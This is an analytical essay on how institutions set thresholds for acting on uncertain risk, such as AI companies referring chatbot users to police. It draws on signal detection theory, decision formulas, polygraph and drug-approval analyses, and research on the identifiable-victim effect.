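# Identified and Statistical Victims in Setting and Judging Safety Thresholds

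## Threshold decisions and the people each error harms

Institutions that watch for rare disasters must set a threshold, the level of suspicion or evidence at which they act. Doctors who screen for cancer, airport security officials and judges who rule on pretrial detention have long made such decisions, and companies that run AI chatbots now make them too.

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot on several evenings about the people he believes ruined his life. He asks how past attackers chose their targets, and then how quickly police could reach a certain shopping centre. Software flags the conversation and an employee reads it. The man may be planning an attack, or he may be writing a novel, venting, or unwell but not dangerous. Thousands of other users have written similar things. Almost none of them will ever hurt anyone, but the employee cannot tell which ones will. The company has to decide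 whether to tell the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company makes this decision for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained reviewers read them in context. A limited subset goes on to a deeper investigation under structured criteria, and OpenAI tells the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A report that a company makes to police on its own initiative is called a referral. The procedure has separate thresholds for flagging a conversation, closing an account, opening an investigation and calling the police, and a mistake does more harm at each step. Closing a harmless person's account is an annoyance, but sending police to their home can be much worse.

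### Misses and false alarms

A threshold can fail through a miss, in which the institution does not act and the harm occurs, or a false alarm, in which it acts against someone who would have done no harm. Both terms come from signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar and which describes yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence mathematically. *Beyond detection rate*, which includes a short primer on the theory, also names the two correct outcomes. A hit occurs when the observer responds to a real signal, and a correct rejection occurs when there is no signal and the observer does nothing.

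Errors occur because dangerous and harmless cases can look alike. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure, which doctors use as evidence of glaucoma. In their example, normal eyes have pressures between 0 and 40, and eyes with glaucoma have pressures between 10 and 50. If doctors treat every eye at 10 or above, they miss no glaucoma but treat many healthy eyes. If they treat only eyes above 40, they treat no healthy eyes but miss every diseased eye at 40 or below. Any threshold in between produces some of both errors.

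Swets and colleagues quantify the trade-off with a second example, breast cancer screening. A doctor might order further tests when the estimated probability of cancer reaches 5 per cent, or use a more lenient threshold of 2 per cent. Each cell below gives the figure for the 5 per cent threshold first, then the figure for the 2 per cent threshold.

| | Of 100 women with cancer | Of 100 women without cancer |
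|---|---|---|
| **Doctor orders more tests** | Hits: 80, rising to 95 | False alarms: 20, rising to 50 |
| **Doctor does nothing** | Misses: 20, falling to 5 | Correct rejections: 80, falling to 50 |

With the lower threshold, a doctor with the same skill and equipment finds 15 more cancers and frightens 30 more healthy women. For simplicity, the example uses equal numbers of women with and without cancer. Among chatbot users, the harmless far outnumber the dangerous, so the same shift in percentages would add far more false alarms for each miss it prevented.

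Only better evidence reduces both errors at once, and there are limits to how much it can help. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns (2022) calculated how often a screening score would misclassify airline passengers if the low-risk and higher-risk groups were the same size and both errors were given equal weight. When the groups' average scores are one standard deviation apart, the score misclassifies about 30 per cent of each group. At two standard deviations the figure is about 15 per cent, and getting it near 5 per cent takes a gap of more than three. For common diagnostic tests, from polygraphs to cancer screening, the gap is mostly between one and two standard deviations. Nobody has published a comparable figure for predicting violence from chatbot conversations, and there is no obvious reason to expect those predictions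 to be unusually accurate.

Some error will therefore remain, and someone has to choose which kind to have more of. Scurich and colleagues call the acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment". Any threshold implies a view of how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid a miss, so an institution that sets one has made this trade-off even if it never states it.

In one respect the medical example makes the choice look easier than it is, because a woman who goes for screening runs the risk of both a missed cancer and a false alarm. She could in principle say which error she would rather risk. When a company decides whether to refer a user, a miss harms the people the user attacks and a false alarm harms the user, so whoever sets the threshold is weighing harm to some people against harm to others. Meyerson (2009), in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*,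 examines this difficulty in laws that restrict people because of what they might do. Such laws rest on the probability of future harm, so they will catch some people who were never dangerous. Meyerson rejects two lines of argument that would make this problem seem less serious.

### Identified and statistical people

The people on the two sides of this choice also differ in how easy they are to picture. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished individual lives from statistical ones in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs a costly operation to live until Christmas, he wrote, people will flood the post office with small change for her. But if they hear that Massachusetts hospitals will decline without a sales tax, and that slightly more patients will die preventable deaths, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks".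 Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) open *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* with this passage, then describe their own experiments on whether, and why, people favour the girl.

Schelling wanted to help governments value safety, a problem that had already come up in military planning. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces it to a study completed in 1950 by the RAND Corporation, a research institute then working for the US Air Force. The analysts wanted to find the best mix of bombers for a strike on the Soviet Union, but they gave the lives of aircrew no weight because they saw no way to quantify them. The best option in their model was to send large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. This infuriated Air Force commanders, many of whom were former pilots and could imagine themselves in the cockpit.

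Schelling set aside the worth of any known person's life and asked what people would pay for a lower chance of death. Banzhaf illustrates the idea with a city of one million people where a clean-air policy cuts each resident's risk of early death by only one in 500,000. The policy should save two lives, but no resident will ever know whether theirs was one of them.

An identified person is someone already picked out as the one who is or will be harmed, even if nobody knows their name or face. A statistical person is someone who will be harmed but whom nobody can yet pick out from a group at risk. Schelling gives his girl an age and a hair colour, but a person can be identified without such details. Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* gives an example. One miner is trapped and will certainly die without a rescue, which makes him an identified person.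 The money for the rescue could instead improve safety for 100 other miners, lowering each one's risk of death by almost one percentage point. Either choice saves about one life on average.

Identified and statistical victims differ in degree. Jenni and Loewenstein describe a continuum from small risks spread over a whole population to certain death for every member of a group. If 120 people are likely to die in a plane crash this year, they are a small fraction of the millions who fly. Once a plane carrying 120 people has crashed and killed everyone aboard, the victims are the entire group.

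A decision can be judged ex ante, by the risks and information that existed when the institution made it, or ex post, by the harms that people end up suffering. Consider a company that left 10,000 similar users alone, one of whom later killed people. Judged ex ante, its decision about that user was exactly as good or bad as its decisions about the other 9,999. Judged ex post, it was worse than the others because people died after it.

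Jenni and Loewenstein distinguish between valuing a rescue before and after the event that creates the danger. They observe that judging afterwards makes it harder to compare costs with benefits and makes responsibility and blame more prominent.

### How the identified person changes

When the company in the opening example makes its decision, the man it might refer is an identified person. The employee has read his words, can look up his account, and knows that the man will bear the consequences of a referral. His possible victims are statistical, because they could be anyone in the shopping centre on some future day, if an attack happens at all.

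If the company stays silent and the man attacks, the positions reverse. The dead and injured are now identified victims, with names, photographs and families. The harmless users who wrote similar things, and whom the company would have reported to the police under a lower threshold, are now the statistical ones. The company may still have a list of their accounts, but nobody can say which of them the police would have arrested or which would have lost a job after being reported, and the users don't know they were spared anything.

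| When | People whom a false alarm harms | People whom a miss harms |
|---|---|---|
| **At the decision** | Identified: the flagged user | Statistical: unknown members of the public |
| **After a miss** | Statistical: harmless users whom a lower threshold would have exposed | Identified: the dead and injured |
| **After a referral, with no attack** | Identified: the user, though perhaps nobody can show that the alarm was false | Statistical: people who may or may not have been in danger |

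The last row describes a lasting asymmetry in the evidence. An attack proves that a threat was missed, but there is seldom proof that an alarm was false, because an arrest that prevents a crime and an arrest of a harmless man can look the same afterwards. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's side of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child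 or put an innocent man in custody for 54 days, and the absence of an attack is consistent with both.

Judges face the same difficulty in pretrial detention. *Unnecessary Incarceration* (2020) calls separating necessary from unnecessary detention incredibly difficult, perhaps impossible, because the decision rests on a conjecture about dangerousness. It also says judges cannot escape the fear of releasing a dangerous person. That fear complicates the table's first row. The flagged user may be the only identified person at the moment of decision, but an official who imagines next month's headlines is already picturing named victims. Being identified also does not guarantee sympathy, especially for someone who has just typed a threat.

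Not every case fits the pattern. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, noted the places she went, and claimed to have bought guns. OpenAI told the FBI, police arrested him, and he later pleaded guilty; his lawyer said that he had owned no guns. When OpenAI made its decision, the possible victim was as identifiable as the user, as was the farmer's son in Brazil. The reversal is sharpest for attacks on schools, crowds and public places, where the user has named nobody in particular.

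### Three questions about one decision

After an attack, people tend to argue at the same time about whether the threshold was right, whether the institution applied it correctly, and who should pay for the harm. OpenAI faced all three questions after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The answers are independent, and each question requires different evidence.

Whether a threshold was right depends on how it performs across all the cases it governs. Neither a single miss nor a single arrest that stops a plot can settle the question. Even a good threshold produces misses, and in the screening example the lenient cut-off still overlooks 5 cancers in 100. A count of both errors, or at least of what followed each referral, would help if it were set against the number of people monitored. OpenAI has published little of this. Rijo points out that it reported more than 200 referrals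 between July and September 2026 without giving the number of users or conversations behind them, the number of arrests or charges that followed, or a total for any earlier quarter.

Whether the company applied its threshold correctly depends on the facts of one case. A reviewer may have misread a conversation that plainly met the threshold, or the software may never have flagged it. Either error can happen when the threshold itself is sound, and staff can also apply a bad threshold correctly.

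A rule is hard to separate from its application when it is stated in words. OpenAI describes its referral criteria as flexible, meaning it can see an imminent and credible risk even if a user has not mentioned a target, means and timing. This is sensible because few attackers mention all three. But two conscientious reviewers could disagree about the same conversation, and the company could begin referring many more or many fewer people without changing its published standard.

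A legal system might make a company compensate the victims of a miss even when its threshold was sound and its staff made no mistake, on the ground that the company profits from the service and can bear the loss more easily than a bereaved family. It might instead hold only the attacker liable. It must also decide whether a company that was not at fault should compensate a harmless user who loses a job or spends weeks in custody after a referral, although that user will usually struggle to prove that the alarm was false. If victims of misses can recover money and victims of false alarms cannot, a company has a financial reason to lower its threshold, whether or not doing so reduces overall harm.

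## How rarity and the costs of error set a threshold

Whether a lower threshold reduces overall harm depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that a flagged user will attack if nobody intervenes
- H, the harm an attack does
- F, the harm a false alarm does to a harmless user
- q, the chance that a referral prevents an attack that would otherwise happen

H and F are averages. One attack may injure a single person and another may kill twenty. Most false alarms might end with a short visit from the police, and a few with weeks in custody.

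### The decision rule

Suppose the company refers a flagged user. With probability p the user was going to attack, and the referral then prevents the attack with probability q, so on average it avoids harm of pqH. With probability 1 − p the user is harmless and suffers F, so on average the referral causes harm of (1 − p)F. Referring does more good than harm when

pqH > (1 − p)F

Adding pF to both sides and then dividing by F + qH gives the threshold:

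p > F / (F + qH)

The company can use this rule without putting a price on a life, because it needs only the cost ratio, H/F, which is how many times worse one miss is than one false alarm. If every referral works, a cost ratio of 4 gives a threshold of 1/5, or 20 per cent. A ratio of 1,000 lowers the threshold to about 0.1 per cent, so the company should refer even people who are almost certainly harmless.

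People often forget q. In medicine, the standard version of this rule tells a doctor how probable an illness must be before treatment makes sense, but it allows only for wrong diagnoses. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extends it to treatments that sometimes fail. The correction can be large. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) cites a 1991 study of lead poisoning that put the cost of a missed case at $6,159 and the cost of a correctly diagnosed case at $4,361. A diagnosis therefore saved only $1,798, or 29 per cent of the cost of a miss. A threshold based on the full $6,159 would have been much too low.

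The rule leaves out the harm a referral does to someone who really was planning an attack, the loss of privacy for users whose conversations employees read and then dismiss, and the attacks that people abandon because they know the company is watching. It also implies that enough false alarms can outweigh a death, which some philosophers reject.

### Why rarity matters so much

An employee cannot read p off a conversation, because p also depends on the base rate, the share of the whole monitored population that would cause the harm. Bayes' theorem combines the two. It starts from the odds that a random user is an attacker and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often attackers write such things than harmless users do. If b is the base rate, the company should refer a user when

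likelihood ratio > (1 − b)/b × F/(qH)

This is the optimal threshold from signal detection theory, expressed in terms of referrals. Swets and colleagues' general formula also multiplies the odds against the condition by a ratio of costs and benefits. In one of their examples, the condition is present half the time and being right matters twice as much when it is present. The required likelihood ratio is then 1/2, so the decision-maker should act even when the evidence mildly favors the condition being absent. In another, all errors are equally bad and the condition is present in a third of cases, so the required ratio is 2.

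Kaivanto and Steel show how much the base rate alone can change the best threshold. They take a test for tuberculosis, hold the cost ratio at 400, and assume that the average scores of sick and healthy people are one standard deviation apart. With 50 cases per 100,000 people, their figure for the United States, the best threshold flags 1.6 per cent of healthy people and finds 14 per cent of cases. In Zambia's Lusaka province, with 870 cases per 100,000, the best threshold flags 78 per cent of healthy people and finds 96 per cent of cases.

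Tools that predict violence have mostly been shown to work where violence is common. Swets and colleagues describe the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which its developers built from the records of more than 600 men at a maximum-security hospital in Canada. Over about seven years, 55 per cent of the high scorers committed a new violent offence, against 19 per cent of the low scorers. That difference is useful in a group where 31 per cent of all the men reoffended, but a high score was only about 2.7 times as common among the men who reoffended as among those who did not. If one user in 10 million is an attacker, evidence of that strength raises the probability that a particular user is an attacker to less than 3 in 10 million.

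### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A chatbot has 100 million users, 10 of whom would attack someone. An automated system flags 8 of the 10 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Human reviewers then dismiss 99 per cent of the flagged harmless users and, by mistake, two of the flagged attackers.

| Stage | Would attack | Harmless | Probability of attack (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
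| All users | 10 | 99,999,990 | 0.00001% |
| After automated flagging | 8 | about 100,000 | 0.008% |
| After human review | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |

Both stages work very well by ordinary standards, and there are still 167 harmless users for every attacker at the end.

Suppose that one attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. If referring a would-be attacker always prevents the attack, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent and the company should refer all 1,006 people. Doing so would prevent six attacks, which are as bad as 6,000 false alarms, and cause 1,000 false alarms. If referring a would-be attacker prevents the attack only one time in ten, the threshold rises to about 1 per cent and the company should refer no one. Referring everyone would then prevent 0.6 attacks on average, equivalent to 600 false alarms, and still cause 1,000. The company should refer the group only if q, the chance that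 referring a would-be attacker prevents the attack, is above one in six.

Two reasonable people could therefore agree about everything in the table and disagree about whether to call the police. One might think officers can usually stop an attacker they have been told about, while the other might expect them to find a man who has broken no law, talk to him and leave. Evidence about what happens after referrals could narrow that disagreement. It would help less with a disagreement about the cost ratio, which is partly a question of values. With q at one in ten, someone who thinks an attack is as bad as 2,000 false alarms would refer everyone, and someone who thinks it is only as bad as 1,000 would refer no one.

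The company faces an all-or-nothing choice here only because the example treats the 1,006 people as equally suspicious. Real cases vary, so the rule applies to the weakest case the company refers rather than to the average. Suppose referring an attacker always prevents the attack, and the company lowers its threshold so that reviewers keep 7 attackers and 5,000 harmless users. The average probability of attack is 0.14 per cent, still above the 0.1 per cent threshold. But the change has added 4,000 false alarms to prevent one more attack, and preventing one attack justifies only 1,000 false alarms.

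Better detection does more good. If reviewers narrowed the group to the same 6 attackers and only 500 harmless users, p would be 1.2 per cent, and referral would be worthwhile even with q at one in ten. A company could also try to raise q, for instance by sending police a fuller account of the conversation. Doubling q to one in five would halve the threshold to 0.5 per cent and justify referring the original 1,006 users.

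### Several responses and several thresholds

Besides calling the police or staying silent, a company can close the account, have a trained person contact the user, or notify a relative the user has named. Each response has its own F and q, and so its own threshold. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker with several graded actions can set two or three thresholds on the same scale of probability.

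The figures below are also invented. An attack still counts as 1,000 times as bad as a false referral, and the other harms are measured on the same scale.

| Response | Harm to a harmless user | Chance of preventing an attack | Better than the row above when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the account | 0.01 | 2% | 0.05% (compared with doing nothing) |
| Contact the user | 0.03 | 4% | 0.1% |
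| Notify a relative | 0.15 | 7% | 0.4% |
| Refer to police | 1 | 10% | 2.8% |

At 0.6 per cent, the company should notify a relative. The table also shows that adding a milder option raises the threshold for a harsher one. When the only alternative was to do nothing, referral needed a probability of about 1 per cent. Now it needs 2.8 per cent, because it has to prevent enough additional attacks to justify the additional harm. Real responses may not rank so neatly by harm and effectiveness. A relative may be the person in danger, and a user whose account the company closes may carry on with another chatbot that nobody monitors.

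Gathering more evidence is also a response. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets out two probability thresholds for doctors, who should neither test nor treat below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and order a test in between. In the invented example, human review is the test. A probability of 0.008 per cent is too low to justify calling the police but may be high enough to justify reading the conversation.

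### Screening employees for spies

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied this kind of arithmetic to the polygraph tests that the Department of Energy was using to look for spies among employees at its weapons laboratories. The council's committee, which reviewed the science, imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. Given a random spy and a random loyal employee, such a test would pick out the spy 90 per cent of the time. The committee thought real polygraphs were less accurate than this.

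| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| High, to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the low threshold, 99.5 per cent of the people who fail are loyal, while with the high one most of the spies pass. The committee called this an unacceptable choice and concluded that the test was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

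The same test looks far better in a criminal investigation. The National Research Council calculated that if half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. It also found that the number of false alarms per correctly identified liar depends far more on the base rate than on the test's accuracy or the threshold. That number is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is lying than when half are.

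The committee also worried about employees who pass, because officials at several agencies seemed to believe that passing cleared them of suspicion. When spies are this rare, a pass adds little to what was already known, that almost nobody is a spy, and an agency that reads more into it may relax its other precautions. The committee thought polygraphs might still deter some spies or frighten them into confessing. It advised that agencies that kept using them should treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as a basis for action against an employee. Under this graded response, a half-per-cent probability that someone is a spy can justify a closer look but not a dismissal.

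### Error rates in drug approval

Drug regulators also have to weigh the risk of approving a drug that does not work, which exposes patients to side effects for nothing, against the risk of rejecting one that does. Clinical trials conventionally allow a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass, whatever disease it is for. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what figure the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should use to minimise the expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best figure was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, so the conventional standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the best figure was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the standard was too lax.

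*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the analysis, sets out the method in detail. It scores the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using US data on deaths and disability among people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05 and the side effects of medical treatment 0.07. For each patient, rejecting a working drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, while rejecting a working drug for prostate cancer is slightly less bad than approving a useless one. The model combines these ratios with the number of patients, the harm done during the trial itself and an assumed 50 per cent chance that the drug works. It then finds the combination of trial size and threshold that does the least expected harm.

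The direction of these results is more convincing than the exact figures. When Montazerhodjat and Lo raised the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50 to 60 per cent, the best error rate rose from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. The model also sets the harm of rejecting a working drug equal to the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would cure everyone. Many cancer drugs add only months of life, and allowing for that would make the best threshold stricter, as a lower q would.

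The FDA has not adopted this approach as its general standard. The FDA says its draft guidance on Bayesian methods covers their use in providing the main evidence that a drug is safe and effective. But *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, points out that the first design approach in the guidance is still to calibrate a trial to its rate of false approvals. This fixes the rate of false approvals in advance, whereas Isakov and colleagues would derive it from the costs of both kinds of error.

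### What if the numbers are guesses?

It is fair to object that nobody knows H, F or q, and that a formula based on guesses only looks precise. The National Research Council's committee took this view of polygraph screening. It declined to recommend a quantitative cost-benefit analysis because the evidence for many of the inputs was weak. It also saw no scientific way to put some of the costs and benefits, such as morale at the national laboratories and a slightly better chance of catching a spy, on one scale. For referrals, q may be the hardest number to estimate, because a prevented attack can look like a false alarm.

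The usual reply is that any threshold already implies a range of values for these numbers. The polygraph table gives an example. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 6 more spies and puts 1,559 more loyal employees under suspicion. If catching a spy prevents the harm, an agency that chooses the low threshold is acting as if a missed spy is at least 260 times as bad as a false alarm. An agency that prefers the high threshold to both the low one and no test is acting as if that ratio is between about 20 and 260.

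Kaivanto and Steel call this reverse engineering. They caution that the implied values would justify a threshold but may have nothing to do with why anyone chose it. Many thresholds remain in use out of habit. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, adds that people who make medical decisions are often unaware of the ratio of benefits to harms behind their choices, or reluctant to reveal it. Working out the ratio lets others challenge it. Montazerhodjat and Lo did this for the 2.5 per cent standard and found that it suits a disease with a severity between 0.02 and 0.04, at or below the mildest of the 25 leading causes of death they studied.

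Some institutions try to avoid setting a cost ratio by capping the rate of one error and accepting whatever rate of the other follows. This can produce trade-offs that nobody would have chosen openly. Scurich and colleagues considered airport screening that sends low-risk passengers through a faster queue. With a moderately accurate risk score, letting only 1 per cent of higher-risk passengers into that queue would also keep out about 90 per cent of low-risk passengers.

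Working out the values that a threshold implies does not improve the guesses behind it, but the rule is still usable because it often needs only rough estimates. In the invented example, referring all 1,006 people is worthwhile if q multiplied by the cost ratio is more than 167. Someone who thinks that at least half of referrals work and that an attack is at least 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm needs no further precision, since the product is at least 500. But if they think q could be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent, these estimates don't settle the question, and they would learn more from following up past referrals than from refining the cost ratio.

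The two real analyses also largely agree about who should supply the values. The National Research Council wanted elected officials or their appointees to make the trade-off, with scientists describing the likely consequences of each option. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggested that a board of patient representatives estimate the costs of both errors, and that FDA officials treat those estimates as advice when they decide. An AI company that sets its own referral threshold has neither arrangement unless it creates one, and its errors also affect members of the public who have never used its product.

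## Whether people help identified victims more

The identifiable-victim effect is the reported tendency to help an identified victim more than statistical ones. If people care more about identified victims, the cost ratio they give will depend on who is identified when they are asked for it.

The usual example is Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old girl who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas in 1987. Strangers gave her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein observe that similar sums spent on preventive health care could save hundreds of children. By their account, though, the donations came in the months after her rescue, when money could no longer help save her. The case also cannot show which feature of her situation moved people to give, because Jessica had a name and a face, would certainly have died without help, and was the only person in the well.

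### Four possible causes

Jenni and Loewenstein tried to separate these features. In their first study, 127 people, most of them students, read scenarios that came in pairs, with the two scenarios in each pair differing in one respect. One group of 86 rated the importance of acting in each scenario without knowing which ones formed a pair. The other 41 saw each pair together and chose between the two scenarios. The table gives the first group's results.

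| Possible cause | Scenarios | Rated the first higher | Rated the second higher | Rated them equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | A young secretary on her way to see her parents is badly hurt in a crash, or "a person" is | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | Contaminated yogurt will kill exactly 10 buyers, or each of 1,000 buyers has a 1 per cent chance of dying | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Share of the group saved | A road scheme saves all 25 people who die each year at one interchange, or 25 of the 50,000 who die nationally | 44 | 13 | 29 |
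| Ex post or ex ante | A pesticide has already poisoned someone, or is about to | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Vividness made no significant difference, and people slightly preferred prevention to rescue. Certainty affected ratings when people judged the scenarios separately but not when they compared them directly, which suggests that they would not defend a preference based on certainty on reflection. Only the share of the group saved mattered in both the separate ratings and the direct comparisons. Among those who saw the two road schemes together, 21 chose the one that saved 25 out of 25, and 3 chose the other.

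Jenni and Loewenstein acknowledge that the scenarios had flaws. A scheme that saves everyone at one interchange may sound more likely to work. People can blame a food company for contamination more easily than for an allergy. The easiest way to prevent the pesticide poisoning was not to spray the field.

Their second study, with 121 adults at Pittsburgh airport, used better scenarios. In one, an earthquake had trapped a man in a collapsed garage, and closing a nearby freeway would slightly reduce the danger to him but delay about 230,000 cars a day. Some participants read only that he was "a man". Others read about his job, his wife and his three-year-old son, and some also saw a photograph. Neither the details nor the photograph consistently increased support for closing the freeway, and participants who saw a photograph said they cared least. The share of the group saved was again the only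 one of the four causes with any evidence behind it, though this time the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

One scenario in that study concerned an official's decision rather than a donation. Participants imagined running a hospital on a tight budget. Some refused a child dying of lead poisoning an expensive experimental treatment that had a 0.1 per cent chance of working. Others refused to pay for lead screening of all local children, when there was a 0.1 per cent chance that any child would be exposed to a fatal level. In both versions a child then died. Those who had refused the treatment felt more responsible for the child, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

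Refusing the treatment and refusing the screening looked equally harmful beforehand, but not after a child had died. The treatment would almost certainly have failed, whereas screening would probably have found the child who died. This means participants felt more responsible for the death they could hardly have prevented. This may be the paper's most relevant result for anyone who sets a threshold, but the participants were travellers imagining a job they had never done, and the two scenarios differed in all four respects at once.

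### Identification without a name or a face

The share of the group saved might explain the whole effect, since a single identified victim is always one out of one. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, doubted this and looked for a way to identify someone without revealing anything about them. In a laboratory game, 76 students each received $10 in tokens, and then half of the players in each session lost theirs by drawing a card. Each player who kept the money could give some of it to a player who had lost theirs and was known only by a number. Some drew this number just before deciding how much to give, and others just after.

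Players who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, and those who had not gave $2.12. In the first group, 46 per cent gave at least half their money, compared with 19 per cent in the second. Neither group knew anything about the recipient, so the only difference was whether the recipient had already been chosen at random.

In the second experiment, researchers paid 234 people in airports, shopping centres and other public places around Pittsburgh $5 each for an unrelated survey. They then gave them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for poor families. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already decided which one would get the next house or that it would decide later. It never said which family. People who were told the charity had already decided gave $2.93 on average, and those who were told it would decide later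 gave $2.33.

These experiments come closest to testing identification itself. If the result is real, people could give a victim extra weight even before a newspaper has printed a photograph. But the evidence is thin, because both differences only just reached or modestly passed the usual standard of significance. In the laboratory, the researchers also assigned whole sessions of up to ten students to one version of the game, so they had fewer independent comparisons than 76 students would suggest.

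### One child, eight children and millions

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The identified victim effect*, asked whether people also help groups more when the members are identified. In their second study, 112 students at the Hebrew University read that either one sick child or eight would die without an expensive drug, and said how much they would contribute. Some students also saw the children's names, ages and photographs. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, reproduce the average amounts, which are rounded here and given in local currency.

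| | Identified | Unidentified |
|---|---|---|
| **One child** | 53 | 36 |
| **Eight children** | 30 | 45 |

Identifying the victims seemed to increase contributions for a single child but not for a group. Students also reported the most distress over the single identified child, which led Kogut and Ritov to conclude that emotion was a major source of the effect. A third study, with real money, gave similar results. The averages are imprecise because each came from about 30 students or fewer and the amounts varied enormously. The results also do not fit well with the public response to mass shootings. If this pattern held outside the laboratory, publishing the names and photographs of eight dead children would not increase people's concern.

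The best-known donation experiments came next, in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). The researchers paid people on and around a Pennsylvania campus $5 in one-dollar bills for a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children in a sealed envelope. One version of the request had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and said the money would go to her. The other gave statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. The researchers also varied what people read or did before they decided.

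| Study and sample | What came before the decision | Average gift to Rokia | Average gift after statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (121 people) | Nothing extra | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Study 1 | A short lesson about the identifiable-victim effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Study 3 (159 people) | Nothing extra | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| Study 3 | The statistics, shown together with Rokia's story | $1.43 | – |
| Study 4 (165 people) | Questions about feelings | $2.34 | about $1.50 |
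| Study 4 | Arithmetic problems | $1.19 | about $1.50 |

Study 2, with 99 people, checked that the wording of the lesson did not explain the result. In each of the other studies, statistics or deliberation reduced gifts to Rokia, and nothing raised gifts to the statistical victims. Small and colleagues conclude that careful thought can suppress sympathy for an identified victim but does little to create it for statistical ones. If that is right, teaching reviewers about the effect might only make them care less about the user in front of them.

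The evidence that sympathy caused the difference is weaker than the evidence that donations differed. In the first study, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, although their feelings were more closely correlated with their donations. The two requests also differ in almost every way that Jenni and Loewenstein had tried to separate. Rokia has a photograph and a story, she is one girl rather than one of millions, and the letter says that the money will change her life. Any of these could explain the gap between $2.83 and $1.17.

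### The case against the effect

Later studies have mostly found a much smaller effect or none. Majumder and colleagues summarise a 2016 meta-analysis in which Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments. The average correlation between identifying a victim and the help people gave was 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Donations in the Rokia experiments had a standard deviation of about $2, so an average effect there would have been roughly 20 cents, whereas the first study found $1.66. The effect was almost zero in the three studies with the most statistical power, one of which had 12,802 participants.

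The effect varied with who was identified. The correlation was 0.10 for a single identified victim, but identifying a group did not increase helping. The effect was most reliable for a photographed child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the situation. Lee and Feeley excluded the number-drawing and Habitat for Humanity experiments because they did not count the recipients as victims, so their average provides little evidence about identification without personal detail.

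Even a correlation of 0.05 may be too high if researchers published positive results but not the others. Lee and Feeley checked for this and found little sign of it. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies with a method that averages over several models of publication bias. They found moderate evidence of bias and a corrected correlation of 0.002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

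Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this method pulls estimates towards zero twice, through its assumptions about how large a real effect would be and through the weight it gives to the possibility of no effect. An estimate near zero is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the effect is absent. The ratio of 15 to 1 is a separate result, but it also depends on what the analysts assumed a real effect would look like.

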